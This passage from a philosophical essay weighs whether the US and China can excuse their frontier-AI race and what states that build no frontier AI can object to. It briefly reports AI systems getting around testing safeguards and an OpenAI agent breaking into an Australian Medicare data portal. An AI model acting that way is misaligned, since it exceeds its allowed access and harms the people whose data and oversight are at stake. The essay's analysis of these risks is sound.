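| Trust | Both pause or both race | Only while each expects the other to race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | No, the follower races although the leader has paused |
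| Preemption | Both race | Sometimes |

In the Trust world, the excuse is sincere, but a state could no longer make it if it had reliable assurance that the other would pause. In the Preemption world, two evenly matched states would each race even if the other paused, so neither can blame its rival. The excuse works best for a leader that would gladly pause but faces a follower that will race regardless. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice (a lead of 0.2, with the other values unchanged). If the follower races, the leader has to race too only if C is below about 1.4. Most people would probably put C well above that if the catastrophe were human extinction.

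The same formulas apply to the "no difference" claim. With evenly matched states, the chance of catastrophe is 15% if both race and 12.3% if one of them pauses, so pausing alone achieves little. But the excuse is weaker for a state that is ahead. If the leader has the 88% chance, its pausing alone cuts the risk to 5.7%, while the follower's pausing alone cuts it only to 14.6%.

These results depend heavily on what the preprint means by a pause. It assumes that a state that pauses can still win, and that its system is perfectly safe if it does. The leader in the example still wins 62% of the time when it pauses alone. If it stopped for good, the follower would presumably win and the risk would return to near 15%. The model also assumes that two unified states make a single decision, and it ends when one of them builds superintelligence.

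The 15% has a weak basis. The preprint draws on surveys in which 38% to 51.4% of over 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes such as a permanent loss of control. A figure of 15% doesn't follow from these answers, which are also about advanced AI in general rather than the difference between racing and pausing. With a racing risk of 5%, two evenly matched states could agree to pause only if C were at least 2.9, compared with 1.6 at 15%.

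The preprint argues that governments and the public see the potential harm from losing control as growing, and mentions the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. But it acknowledges that competition still dominates, and its evidence comes mostly from before 2026. Kumari reports that Trump opposes slowing down, which counts against the preprint's argument.

### Is it an emergency, and who made it?

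The driver in *Cordas* had seconds to act, whereas governments have had years to think about the AI race. The excuse could still apply, since a threat can last for years and leave someone with little choice. But Fletcher describes excuses partly as expressions of compassion for human failings under stress, and it is hard to feel that compassion for a government that has analysts to advise it. A state would do better to argue that racing is justified than that it should be excused.

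International law allows a state to plead necessity as an excuse for breaching a duty to other states. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001. The act must be the state's only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states owed the duty or of the international community. The plea fails if the state contributed to the situation. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's claim that environmental danger had forced it to abandon a joint dam project on the Danube. The court found that the peril was not imminent and that Hungary had helped cause the situation.

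Whether a state made its own emergency can depend on how far back one looks. Fletcher raises this problem with the case of a man who hit a bystander while trying to separate two fighting dogs. One can ask whether the man could have known where the bystander was when he raised the stick, or whether he should have been beating the dogs in the first place. Similarly, a president who takes office during the race may find a rival close behind and feel that he has no choice. A longer view includes the American companies that have led the race and the national plan China adopted in 2017 to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.

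Some of the pressure comes from companies' more recent commitments. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the 11 months to August 2026. They argue that investors who have bet on speed won't let the companies slow down. A government that allows such commitments can't blame all of the pressure on its rival.

Not every contribution defeats the plea, though. A driver who chose to work at night didn't create the robbery, even though he could have stayed home, and building better translation software in 2015 didn't threaten anyone's independence. But a state that declares it intends to win a race for dominance can expect its rival to respond, and both powers have made enough such declarations to weaken the plea.

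### Less dangerous options

The driver in *Cordas* said he pulled the emergency brake before he jumped. Even someone acting under compulsion should avoid creating more danger than he needs to.

ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American labs' computing power or their use of AI to automate research would shrink the United States' lead, but probably not eliminate it. Holding new models back for longer testing would probably leave the gap about the same. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the United States has room to slow down, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. He considers several ways this could go wrong, such as China pooling its chips while American companies keep theirs separate, or export controls failing.

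Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider two alternatives to racing. They prefer international cooperation, including shared safety research and agreements that each side can verify. The other is deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage a rival's project if it goes too far. They are unsure about deterrence, partly because an attack on a data center might start a nuclear war.

If Amodei, Parrack and ChinaTalk are right, the United States can go more slowly without giving up its lead, and fear of China excuses only what the United States must do to avoid falling behind. That could still include training very capable models. China has a better case for moving quickly because it is behind. But it would lose little speed by requiring companies to test their safeguards before they publish a model's weights, so the race does not force it to skip that step.

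### The rival and the bystander

If the runaway cab had hit the gunman, he could hardly have complained, because he was the reason the driver jumped. A state that threatens to dominate its rival is in a similar position when the rival builds AI to defend itself. In the AI race, though, each power says the other is making the threat. If both are right, each has weakened its complaint about the other's defensive efforts, but not its complaint about dangers that serve no defensive purpose, such as releasing a model without adequate testing.

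A non-developer state is more like the mother and her children. Kenya, for example, isn't threatening to dominate the United States or China with AI, so neither country can claim to be defending itself against Kenya. In "Self-Defense" (1991), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that a person may kill an attacker to save his own life, but may not kill a bystander to do so. Imposing a risk on a bystander is less serious than killing her, but she still hasn't done anything to make herself a fair target.

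Even if having no choice excused Washington for racing, Kenya would still have a complaint. A justification would have to take account of how racing might harm Kenyans, and the models of national self-interest include only the two competitors' gains and losses. These models can show that a government has a strong motive to race, but not that it is entitled to impose the risk on anyone else. Washington might argue that it is also protecting Kenya from Chinese domination, but that claim about benefits to Kenya would need to be assessed separately from the claim that Washington had no choice.

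## Why mutual exposure does not answer states that develop little AI

The argument that mutual risks cancel applies only when the complaining state also imposes risks. If China objects to the American AI program, the United States can reply that China's program endangers Americans. It can't say this to Barbados, which trains no frontier models. However closely the American and Chinese risks match, Barbados has imposed no risk that either power could cite in reply to its complaint.

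Fletcher argues that mutual risks cancel partly because a victim who creates the same risk has waived some of his own security. Barbados has done nothing from which anyone could infer a waiver, and the United States and China can at most waive their own claims. Two climbers on one rope can accept the danger they pose to each other, but they can't accept the risk of falling stones on behalf of walkers below. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without that state's consent. A treaty in which the United States and China accepted the danger from each other's AI would therefore not bind Barbados, and a waiver merely inferred from their conduct can hardly do more.

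Fletcher's other reason is equal security. A developer state can argue that it asks nobody to bear a danger it does not bear itself, since a runaway system would kill its own people too. But the danger to itself does not excuse the danger to others, any more than it would for a man who smokes in a fireworks store. The two powers have also each given up some security in return for the freedom to build advanced AI, while Barbados has lost the same security and makes no use of that freedom.

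### What these states object to

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it. Some delegations objected to the danger and others to being left behind, though many that mentioned AI did not complain about it.

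The clearest objection to the danger is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched that week. It cites AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real-world systems, and says AI must stay under human control. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

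Two days later, the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the council that individual countries can't contain these risks. If he is right, a state that develops little AI can't protect itself through careful domestic policy. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the same meeting that poorly managed AI could pose "a risk to humanity as a whole". So at least one leading developer accepts that people in these states are at risk too.

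President Trump has called the risks of AI a "hoax" and told the General Assembly that people were exaggerating them, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). If he is right, nobody has a complaint about catastrophe, including the United States and China, but that is because the risks are exaggerated, not because they are mutual.

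Complaints about inequality were more common among the governments covered in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said that the digital divide "cannot become an intelligence divide". Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, said much the same and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that often speaks jointly with China, has also warned that AI could deepen inequality.

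The complaint about danger and the complaint about being left behind can call for opposite remedies. Cheap chips would help Bangladesh catch up but would not make any American or Chinese laboratory safer. A slower race might reduce the danger but leave Bangladesh just as far behind. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said that his government took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that slowing it "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". The risk that the United States and China pose to each other is relevant only to the complaint about danger, not to a request for technology transfer.

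A complaint by Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, fits partly in each group. She argued that every state should have the chance to shape the rules for AI because AI will affect them all. Her argument is close to Maheshwari and Nyholm's objection to domination, and it would hold even if the risk were fairly small.

Some governments were not worried about the danger, or worried more about other things. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said that his country refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia", and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI preemptively. Perhaps such governments waive their own countries' complaints, but neither they nor the two powers can waive Barbados's.

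A break-in in Australia illustrates a complaint about danger on a small scale. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance system. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed this in New York on the day of the Security Council meeting. The Hungarian news site 444 reports in *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026) that OpenAI had told his government only months later, by writing to a general e-mail address. Albanese also signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, which asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, though he may have had reasons other than the break-in.

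Neither OpenAI nor Washington could answer Australia by saying that both countries run this sort of risk, because no Australian AI company was endangering American health data in the same way. Saying that a Chinese agent might have done the same to the United States would not answer Australia either. Australia can also object to the delay, whether or not the agent did any damage. The AI incident reporting channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September would not by itself have given Australia any information, since Australia isn't part of it.

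### The farmer who dusts no crops

Fletcher asks whether everyone in a farming district has to dust crops for the risk to count as mutual, or only half. The question is about protecting minorities, because if half is enough, those who don't spray must put up with the spray as though they did.

Only a minority takes part in building frontier AI. Two of the UN's 193 members lead the race. Adding every other state that Stanford HAI credits with a notable model in 2025 brings the total to six, plus Hong Kong, and about three-quarters of the world's people live elsewhere. Participation is well below Fletcher's lower figure, whether one counts states or people.

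Barbados's complaint would succeed without further argument under the simpler rule that a risk is always nonreciprocal toward anyone who takes no part in the activity. Fletcher's difficulty with that rule is that hardly any risks would offset each other. If one farmer keeps a bull and his neighbor dusts crops, neither takes part in the other's activity, so each would have a full claim against the other.

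A weaker rule would avoid this by letting an outsider's complaint stand unless somebody names a comparable risk that the outsider imposes in return. This rule still allows for the example of the bull, but it requires the developer states to name something Barbados does that imposes a risk comparable to that of building frontier AI.

### A wider pool of risks

Defenders of the mutual exposure argument might say that every state imposes some grave risk on the others. Some burn a lot of coal, some are slow to detect epidemics, and nine have nuclear weapons. They might count AI among these risks, as part of a total that every state both adds to and suffers from.

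Fletcher gives this reply some support because he puts pets and children in one class, even though they are quite different. But he limits the class to risks at the level that people generally accept and share. A man who brings an unruly horse into the city exceeds that level, so the risk from his neighbors' cats doesn't offset the danger from his horse.

Counting other risks along with AI would also strengthen the complaints against the two powers in most cases. China and the United States together produce over 40% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and the average American emits about 14 tons a year, compared with less than half a ton for the average Kenyan. Both powers also have nuclear weapons. Suppose the American AI program carries a 2% yearly risk to everyone, American emissions and weapons add another 0.5 points, and Kenya's emissions and gaps in disease control carry a 0.1%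 risk. Pooling these risks increases Kenya's complaint against the United States from 2 points to 2.4 (2.5 minus 0.1). The figures are invented, but any similar figures would also make the complaint larger.

Pakistan is a harder case because it has about 170 nuclear warheads and so puts other states at risk too. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, mostly through famine, as soot blocked the sun and crops failed. But counting nuclear weapons would not help the United States answer Pakistan's complaint about AI, because the United States has more than 20 times as many warheads. The same study estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people.

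It also makes sense to count these risks separately, for the same reason as with common and directed risk. Pakistan could guard its warheads perfectly and be in just as much danger from AI. So even if its warheads put other states at risk, it can still object to the risk those states create by developing AI.

Weak disease control also differs from AI in that a poor country that detects an outbreak late usually lacks laboratories and doctors, and has not chosen a dangerous activity for profit or power. Other states may still have a complaint, since an epidemic can spread to them, but they already ask a lot of such countries. The International Health Regulations require a state to tell the World Health Organization about a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, whereas Australia waited months to hear about the OpenAI agent.

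### The freedom to join

Another reply is that any state may develop AI. A pedestrian who chooses not to drive still has to accept some danger from traffic, and perhaps a state that chooses not to build AI must likewise accept some danger from it.

Slavny's view that it matters who could have avoided a risk does not support this reply, because joining the race isn't a way to avoid the risk. The man who eats his lunch beside a quarry could have eaten it elsewhere, whereas Kenya would be just as vulnerable to a runaway American system if it had a frontier program of its own. Kenya's program would also add to the danger. In their model of an AI race, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams can make a disaster more likely. If states had to become as dangerous as their neighbors to keep the peace with them, everyone would be less safe.

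*Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969), a case Fletcher discusses, illustrates the difference. The California Supreme Court let bystanders sue the manufacturer of a defective car, stressing that they had no way to protect themselves against the defect. The court counted other drivers as bystanders, along with pedestrians. Those drivers took part in the same activity, but driving their own cars did not protect them against a defect in somebody else's.

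In practice, few states could join the race. The United States and China already have roughly four-fifths of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate. Two campaigning coalitions say American and Chinese companies control over 90% of data center capacity, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). The two figures measure different things, since American companies own data centers abroad, and the coalitions are advocates. A newcomer would have to buy most of its chips from American designers, and the US government decides where those companies may sell.

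In 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. In October 2023 it extended the license requirement to more than 40 other countries, including Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, mainly to stop chips from reaching China through them. A broader rule from January 2025 would have limited how much computing power most of the world could import, with exemptions for 18 close allies. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. The November 2026 tightening was aimed at China.

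A state that needs Washington's permission to buy advanced chips is not free to join the race in the way that a pedestrian is free to buy a car. Washington does grant some licenses. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed one company in the Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips each. Export controls can also affect states that only want to use AI. Fortune (2026) reports that they made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks.

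Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "and everyone else" and that "we're going to keep it that way", according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. It would be odd for a government with that aim to tell other states that they had chosen to stay behind.

Richer states have somewhat more choice. According to a memo described by Uppsala University (2026), a mid-sized economy can either depend on foreign AI, which leaves it open to restrictions and data theft, or limit its use of AI and risk falling irreversibly behind. The memo recommends that such countries pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models. If that is feasible, the freedom to join the race has some value for Germany or Canada as part of a group, but still very little for Belize.

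### Whether they would race if they could

A defender of the two powers might say that non-developer states hold back only because they lack enough chips and engineers. With them, Kenya would build frontier AI as eagerly as anyone, so it deserves no credit for its restraint.

This may be true of some states. At the UN, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that each nation has a right to develop its own models. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said that his country intends to take part in the race to build frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). But it's hard to know what nearly 200 governments would do with resources they have never had, and some states have shown restraint before. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Kazakhstan inherited about 1,400 warheads from the Soviet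 Union and sent them to Russia. Both countries had several motives, including foreign pressure, and Kazakhstan never had full control of its warheads. Still, they gave up a source of great power, and both signed the appeal to control frontier AI.

Even if Kenya would race given the chance, it has not endangered anybody. Similarly, a pedestrian who would speed if he could can still recover damages from a speeding driver who hits him on the sidewalk. Fletcher's test does not consider what risks the victim would have imposed on others if he had been able to.

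What a state would do in another's position matters more to its standing to blame, at least on Fritz and Miller's account of hypocrisy. If Kenya would do exactly what the United States is doing, its moral indignation may be inappropriate. But Kenya could still ask for safer AI, and a neighboring state with no such ambitions could object on its behalf.

### States that shelter under an ally

Australia builds no frontier models, but it depends on the United States for its defense and hosts American intelligence facilities. Japan and most of Europe also rely on American protection. If American AI helps protect these countries, perhaps they share responsibility for the danger it creates.

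Under the articles that the International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the aiding state committed it. A state does not meet this test just by being under an ally's protection, but it might if it provides a base from which the ally directs AI-aided attacks.

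The reply is therefore most plausible for directed risk. If Australia helped the United States use AI against China, Beijing could cite that help in answer to Australia's complaint about Chinese military AI. The reply is much weaker for common risk, because the alliance does little to increase the chance that an American company loses control of an AI system. Australian troops and radar stations do not add to that danger, though a few joint projects might.

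It is also a strange reply for Washington to make. A state that joins an alliance accepts its ordinary risks, but it can still object if its ally acts recklessly. Australia's alliance with the United States did not give OpenAI's agent permission to enter a health data portal. An ally that urged Washington to race ahead without safeguards would have a weaker complaint.

States on friendly terms with China can say the same. When the Group of 77 issues a joint statement with China about inequality, its members are taking a diplomatic position, but they aren't training or paying for Chinese models. The protection that allies receive may be a benefit they ought to weigh against the danger, but it is not a risk they impose on anyone.

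### States in between

Other states contribute to frontier AI without leading it, which weakens their complaints to different degrees. The degree seems to depend on how hard the contribution would be to replace, how freely the state makes it, and how much control the state has over what happens next.

| Role | Example | What weakens its complaint | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Barbados | Pays for some AI services | Nearly all |
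| Supplier of minerals | DR Congo | Sells materials that have many other uses | Nearly all |
| Maker of chip tools | Netherlands | Makes machines that nobody can yet replace | Most |
| Maker of chips | Taiwan | Makes nearly all the leading AI chips | Most against the US, less against China |
| Maker of memory and second-tier models | South Korea | Supplies the leaders and builds models itself | Somewhat less than the Netherlands |
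| Investor and host | United Arab Emirates | Owns part of the business and provides sites for it | Perhaps half against the US, most against China |
| Builder of second-tier models | France | Adds some risk and intends to add more | Most, but with less standing to blame others |

These grades are rough judgments. Nobody has reliable figures for the shares, partly because it is hard to decide how much of a builder's risk to assign to its suppliers. A chip factory causes almost no harm by its own activity, but if we count all the risk that would disappear without it, Taiwan is as responsible for American AI as the United States is. Neither extreme is very plausible, so a supplier should probably bear some share in between.

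Suppose that the American program carries a 2% risk and the Chinese program a 1% risk, and that Taiwan is responsible for a quarter of the American risk because it makes the chips. China could then subtract half a percentage point from Taiwan's complaint about the 1% Chinese risk. The United States could subtract almost nothing from Taiwan's complaint about the American program, since it asked for the chips. Taiwan can also say that it isn't entirely free to stop making them, because it relies on American support against China, which claims the island. None of this reduces Taiwan's complaint about a possible Chinese attack.

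The Netherlands is a step further from the finished models, but a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has kept those machines from China since 2019, partly because of American pressure. Because it can decide who gets them, it has a weaker claim than Barbados to be at the mercy of other states' decisions, though it is still exposed to a danger that comes mostly from American and Chinese laboratories. South Korea's companies supply much of the memory for AI chips and also build models, so its complaint is slightly weaker still.

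The Gulf states are more like business partners of the developers. MGX, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, put money into OpenAI in 2024 and is a founding investor in Stargate, OpenAI's project to build large data centers. The Emirates are also providing the site for one of those centers. Investors are easier to replace than ASML, but nothing forced the Emirates to take part. The farmer whose crops flood when a company floats logs downriver would have a weaker complaint if he owned shares in the company and had rented it the riverbank. The Emirates signed the appeal for control of frontier AI, and they could probably do more about it than most of the signatories. If companies began training their most capable models there, the Emirates would become a developer state.

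The mineral suppliers are at the other end of the scale. Suminwa linked AI infrastructure to Congolese minerals such as cobalt, and South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, made a similar point about Africa's resources when he called for a stake in setting the rules. A developer state could argue that a country which supplies the industry has joined it, but cobalt also goes into phones and cars, and a mining country has little say over where it ends up. According to CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance*, the same two coalitions argue that the communities that provide labor, energy and raw materials have limited influence over AI and don't get a proportional share of the benefits. If they are right, selling cobalt does little to weaken the Congolese complaint.

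France is the clearest case of a state that might change sides. Its models are some way behind the leaders', so they probably add little to the danger of training systems whose properties nobody yet knows, though people could still misuse them. If France's program carried a 0.1% risk and another state's carried 2%, France would keep 1.9 percentage points of its complaint. (Britain is harder to place, because Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.) Macron also wants outsiders to be able to audit AI models, and France convened the Security Council meeting on the dangers. France can consistently pursue both aims while it is behind. If it reaches the frontier, it will be able to ask of the United States and China only what it is prepared to do itself.

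## Whether benefits can stand in for mutual risk

The leading powers have another argument, which doesn't depend on mutual risk. They could say that Kenya doesn't endanger anyone with frontier AI, but that Kenyan doctors, farmers and pupils use what American and Chinese companies build. If Kenya shares the gains, perhaps it has to accept some of the danger. This would be a justification rather than an excuse, so if the argument is sound, the United States and China don't wrong Kenya.

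The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a test for risk in general that suits this argument. *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson 2003) starts from a presumption that nobody may expose another person to risk. Taken strictly, that would forbid driving, so Hansson allows the exposure if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

Two careful drivers pass Hansson's test much as they pass Fletcher's, since each accepts the risk from the other in return for being free to drive. But Hansson's test can also cover people who impose no risk in return, such as a woman who lives near a vaccine factory and has never endangered its owners. Fletcher would call the risk to her nonreciprocal and give her a claim if an explosion injured her. Hansson would let the owners expose her to the risk if the whole arrangement is fair and leaves her better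 off. (Slavny also thinks it matters who benefits.) Fletcher and Hansson could both be right, because the factory might be free to operate and still owe her compensation for an explosion, as with Keating's gasoline trucks.

A system can work to someone's advantage without that advantage being "equitable." If the factory made its owners millions and left her one dollar better off, few people would call her advantage equitable.

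For states that build no frontier AI, the test seems to require four things of the benefit:

1. It reaches the people who bear the risk.
2. It is secure, so that the supplier can't withdraw it at will while the risk remains.
3. It is large enough for the risk.
4. Nobody could provide it at a lower risk.

The case of a drunk driver who takes a passenger home shows why the last condition is needed. The driver has done her a favor, but a sober driver could have done the same.

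### Who gets the gains

According to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. It could make 16.2% of their jobs meaningfully more productive, compared with 18.7% in high-income countries, and it puts 4.5% of their jobs at risk of automation, compared with 14.2%. These benefits depend on governments quickly improving electricity, internet connections, skills and institutions. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools have no reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds have no reliable internet.

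International Monetary Fund staff are more cautious about that region. Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Potential*, estimate that under current conditions AI will raise its productivity by only 0.2% in total over the next decade, compared with about 1% in Europe. Three of them call the 0.2% gain "little more than a rounding error" in Global Issues' *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026). In their best case, productivity rises by 2.1% and the region's economy ends the decade about 4% larger.

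In simplified form, their method multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of workers or firms that use it, and the cost it saves on each task. If AI could help with a fifth of all work, a tenth of firms used it and it cut the cost of those tasks by 30%, productivity would rise by 0.6%. About four-fifths of jobs in sub-Saharan Africa have little exposure to AI, and the low estimate assumes that nobody in those sectors adopts it. The high estimate assumes faster adoption and a much bigger effect on farming, which employs about half the workforce.

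Some people already benefit from AI. Schindler and colleagues cite a study of nearly 40,000 patient visits in Kenya, in which AI support cut diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. They also cite a text-message service whose users got 16.6% more from their fields than a matched group of farmers did.

But these gains have not spread far among the poorest. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) reports that low-income countries account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use. Only a quarter of their people were using the internet in 2022. In the paper's most optimistic scenario, the 2030s would be the strongest decade for global growth since the 1970s. However, all its scenarios assume similar productivity gains in rich and poor countries, an assumption it calls especially optimistic for developing economies. In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Cerutti, Garcia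 Pascual and colleagues expect low-income countries to gain less than rich ones even if their access improves.

The inequality matters because everyone bears much the same risk, while an engineer in San Francisco has gained far more from AI than a farmer in Malawi. But an extra 4% is worth more to a family that struggles to buy food, so a smaller gain in money is not always a smaller gain in welfare. I think the benefit reaches some of the people who bear the risk, but not yet most of the poorest.

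### Access that Washington can withdraw

In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of its more advanced model Mythos 5. Within days, on June 12, the US Commerce Department told the company that both models would be subject to export controls (Dasgupta, *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*, 2026). Anthropic said the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). To comply, Anthropic took both models offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

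The Associated Press called this the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models (*Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline*, carried by Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Gokkoyun (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that "trusted" American organizations had been allowed to use Mythos 5 the week before.

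Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a clinic in Nairobi that used an older one might not have noticed. The order may also have been a sensible precaution, and non-developer states can hardly object to precautions in general. But foreign users had no say in it, and some Americans got access back before they did. Washington can cut off Kenya's access to Fable 5 in a day, but doing so leaves Kenya exposed to the risks from models that American companies train.

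Chinese companies offer access that is harder to withdraw. The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* points out that anyone can download and adapt their open-weight models, while the leading American companies keep theirs on their own servers. Once a Kenyan company has downloaded the weights, neither Beijing nor Washington can take them back, but they can't take them back from a criminal either. The company would still need somewhere to run the model, and Schindler and colleagues warn that cloud services and specialized chips may remain expensive, concentrated and exposed to geopolitical rivalry.

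### How much danger the gains are worth

Studies of pay in dangerous jobs suggest that people in rich countries would give up roughly 1% of a year's income to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. This gives a crude way to compare income with risk.

In the IMF staff's best case, the region's economy is 4% larger after ten years. If the gain builds up evenly, it totals about 20% of one year's income, which at that rate would make up for a 0.2% chance of death over the decade. An AI program with a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone would have a nearly 10% chance of doing so over the same period, almost 50 times as much. If the economy stayed 4% larger for another 30 years, the total gain would still make up for only about a 1.4% chance of death. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the 1% yearly risk is invented and poor people may weigh money against danger differently.

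Income also leaves out much of what people want from development. About 7 in 100 children in sub-Saharan Africa die before they turn five, compared with about 1 in 200 in rich countries. If AI produced a century of progress in a decade, it might close most of that gap, and a parent in Malawi could reasonably accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange. The World Bank doesn't predict this, but the example shows that a benefit could in principle be large enough to make such a risk acceptable.

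The harder condition for developers to meet is that nobody could provide the benefit at a lower risk. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, says that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends "small AI", meaning low-cost tools that can work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. It attributes many of the gains already seen in public services to algorithms that make predictions, such as weather forecasts for farmers. Schindler and colleagues also think Africa can benefit without being at the frontier.

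Some argue that poor countries shouldn't waste money on frontier models of their own because cheap tools bring most of the gains from AI. If that is true, it also weakens the developers' argument, because those gains can't justify the danger of training ever more capable systems.

A developer could reply that without the race there would be fewer cheap tools to download, because the cheap tools depend on the expensive ones. Companies train small models on the output of large ones, and software developers in Africa can now download models that would have been at the frontier a couple of years ago.

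This is true of past models, but people would still have those models during a slowdown. The next model's risk has to be justified by the benefits it adds beyond those of the tools people could have anyway. Those added benefits could be large, since a more capable model might find a treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis that today's models can't.

Banning only the most dangerous systems could keep most of the benefit at a lower risk. In Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, calls for an international ban on superintelligence, by which he means AI vastly more capable than humans and able to overpower states. Such a ban would probably still allow nearly everything described in the World Bank's report. But nobody can reliably tell in advance which model would be superintelligent, and a very cautious limit might also rule out a model that cures tuberculosis.

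### Wanting AI and accepting its risks

Some governments may feel that outsiders have no right to weigh the benefits and risks for them. In September 2026, the leaders of BRICS, a group of 11 countries that includes China, India, South Africa and Ethiopia, met in New Delhi. In a declaration quoted by The Irish Times, they said that AI offers "immense opportunity to stimulate economic growth and sustainable development for all" and called for making it more accessible, especially to the Global South.

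These countries contain nearly half the world's people, and their view deserves weight. It would be patronizing for Norway, which is already rich, to tell Ethiopia that faster development isn't worth the risk. But China belongs to the group, so the declaration is partly a developer state's account of its own industry. In the same passage, the countries call for safety, security and "mitigating potential risks", so they aren't agreeing to accept every risk.

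South Africa's position is clearer. At the summit, President Cyril Ramaphosa said that AI could help reduce poverty and inequality, and he backed Amodei's call for outside checks and government oversight of AI companies. He said people should "neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly". His government also signed the appeal to keep frontier AI under human control. The Congolese foreign minister, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries can't be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should help set standards, according to The Straits Times.

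Nothing here amounts to accepting a catastrophic risk. A villager who asks for a bus service hasn't agreed to a drunk driver.

Using AI doesn't amount to accepting the risk either. If Kenya refused every American and Chinese model, it would lose the benefits and still face nearly the same danger from a runaway system. So Kenyans' use of these models shows only that they prefer the risk with the benefits to the risk alone, not that they would choose both over neither.

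The philosopher Robert Nozick raises a similar doubt in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A man's neighbors set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day, playing music and telling stories. He has enjoyed listening from his window, but Nozick denies that this obliges him to take a turn. Unlike this man, a government that buys AI services sought out the benefit, but it also paid for it. Its purchase doesn't oblige it to accept the risks of AI development as well, just as buying medicine from a drug company doesn't oblige a man to let the company pollute his river.

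A government could instead accept the risk openly. Nigeria's vice president came fairly close to doing so when he dismissed the "paranoia" about AI. Plainly accepting the risk would weaken a government's own complaint, but it is much less clear whether the government could also give up its people's complaints.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers whether the informed consent that doctors seek from patients could work for the risks of advanced AI. If every person had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead. With anything less, some people would bear the risk without agreeing to it, and Häggström cites Hansson's view that this shouldn't count as informed consent. He concludes that AI companies need democratic consent instead, from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. He thinks no such elections have taken place.

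Governments accept some risks for their people, such as when they license a nuclear power station. But a later government can close the station, and most of the country would survive an accident there and could hold someone responsible. Several of the governments behind the BRICS declaration don't hold free elections, which makes it harder for them to claim that their people have agreed.

### Benefits against extinction

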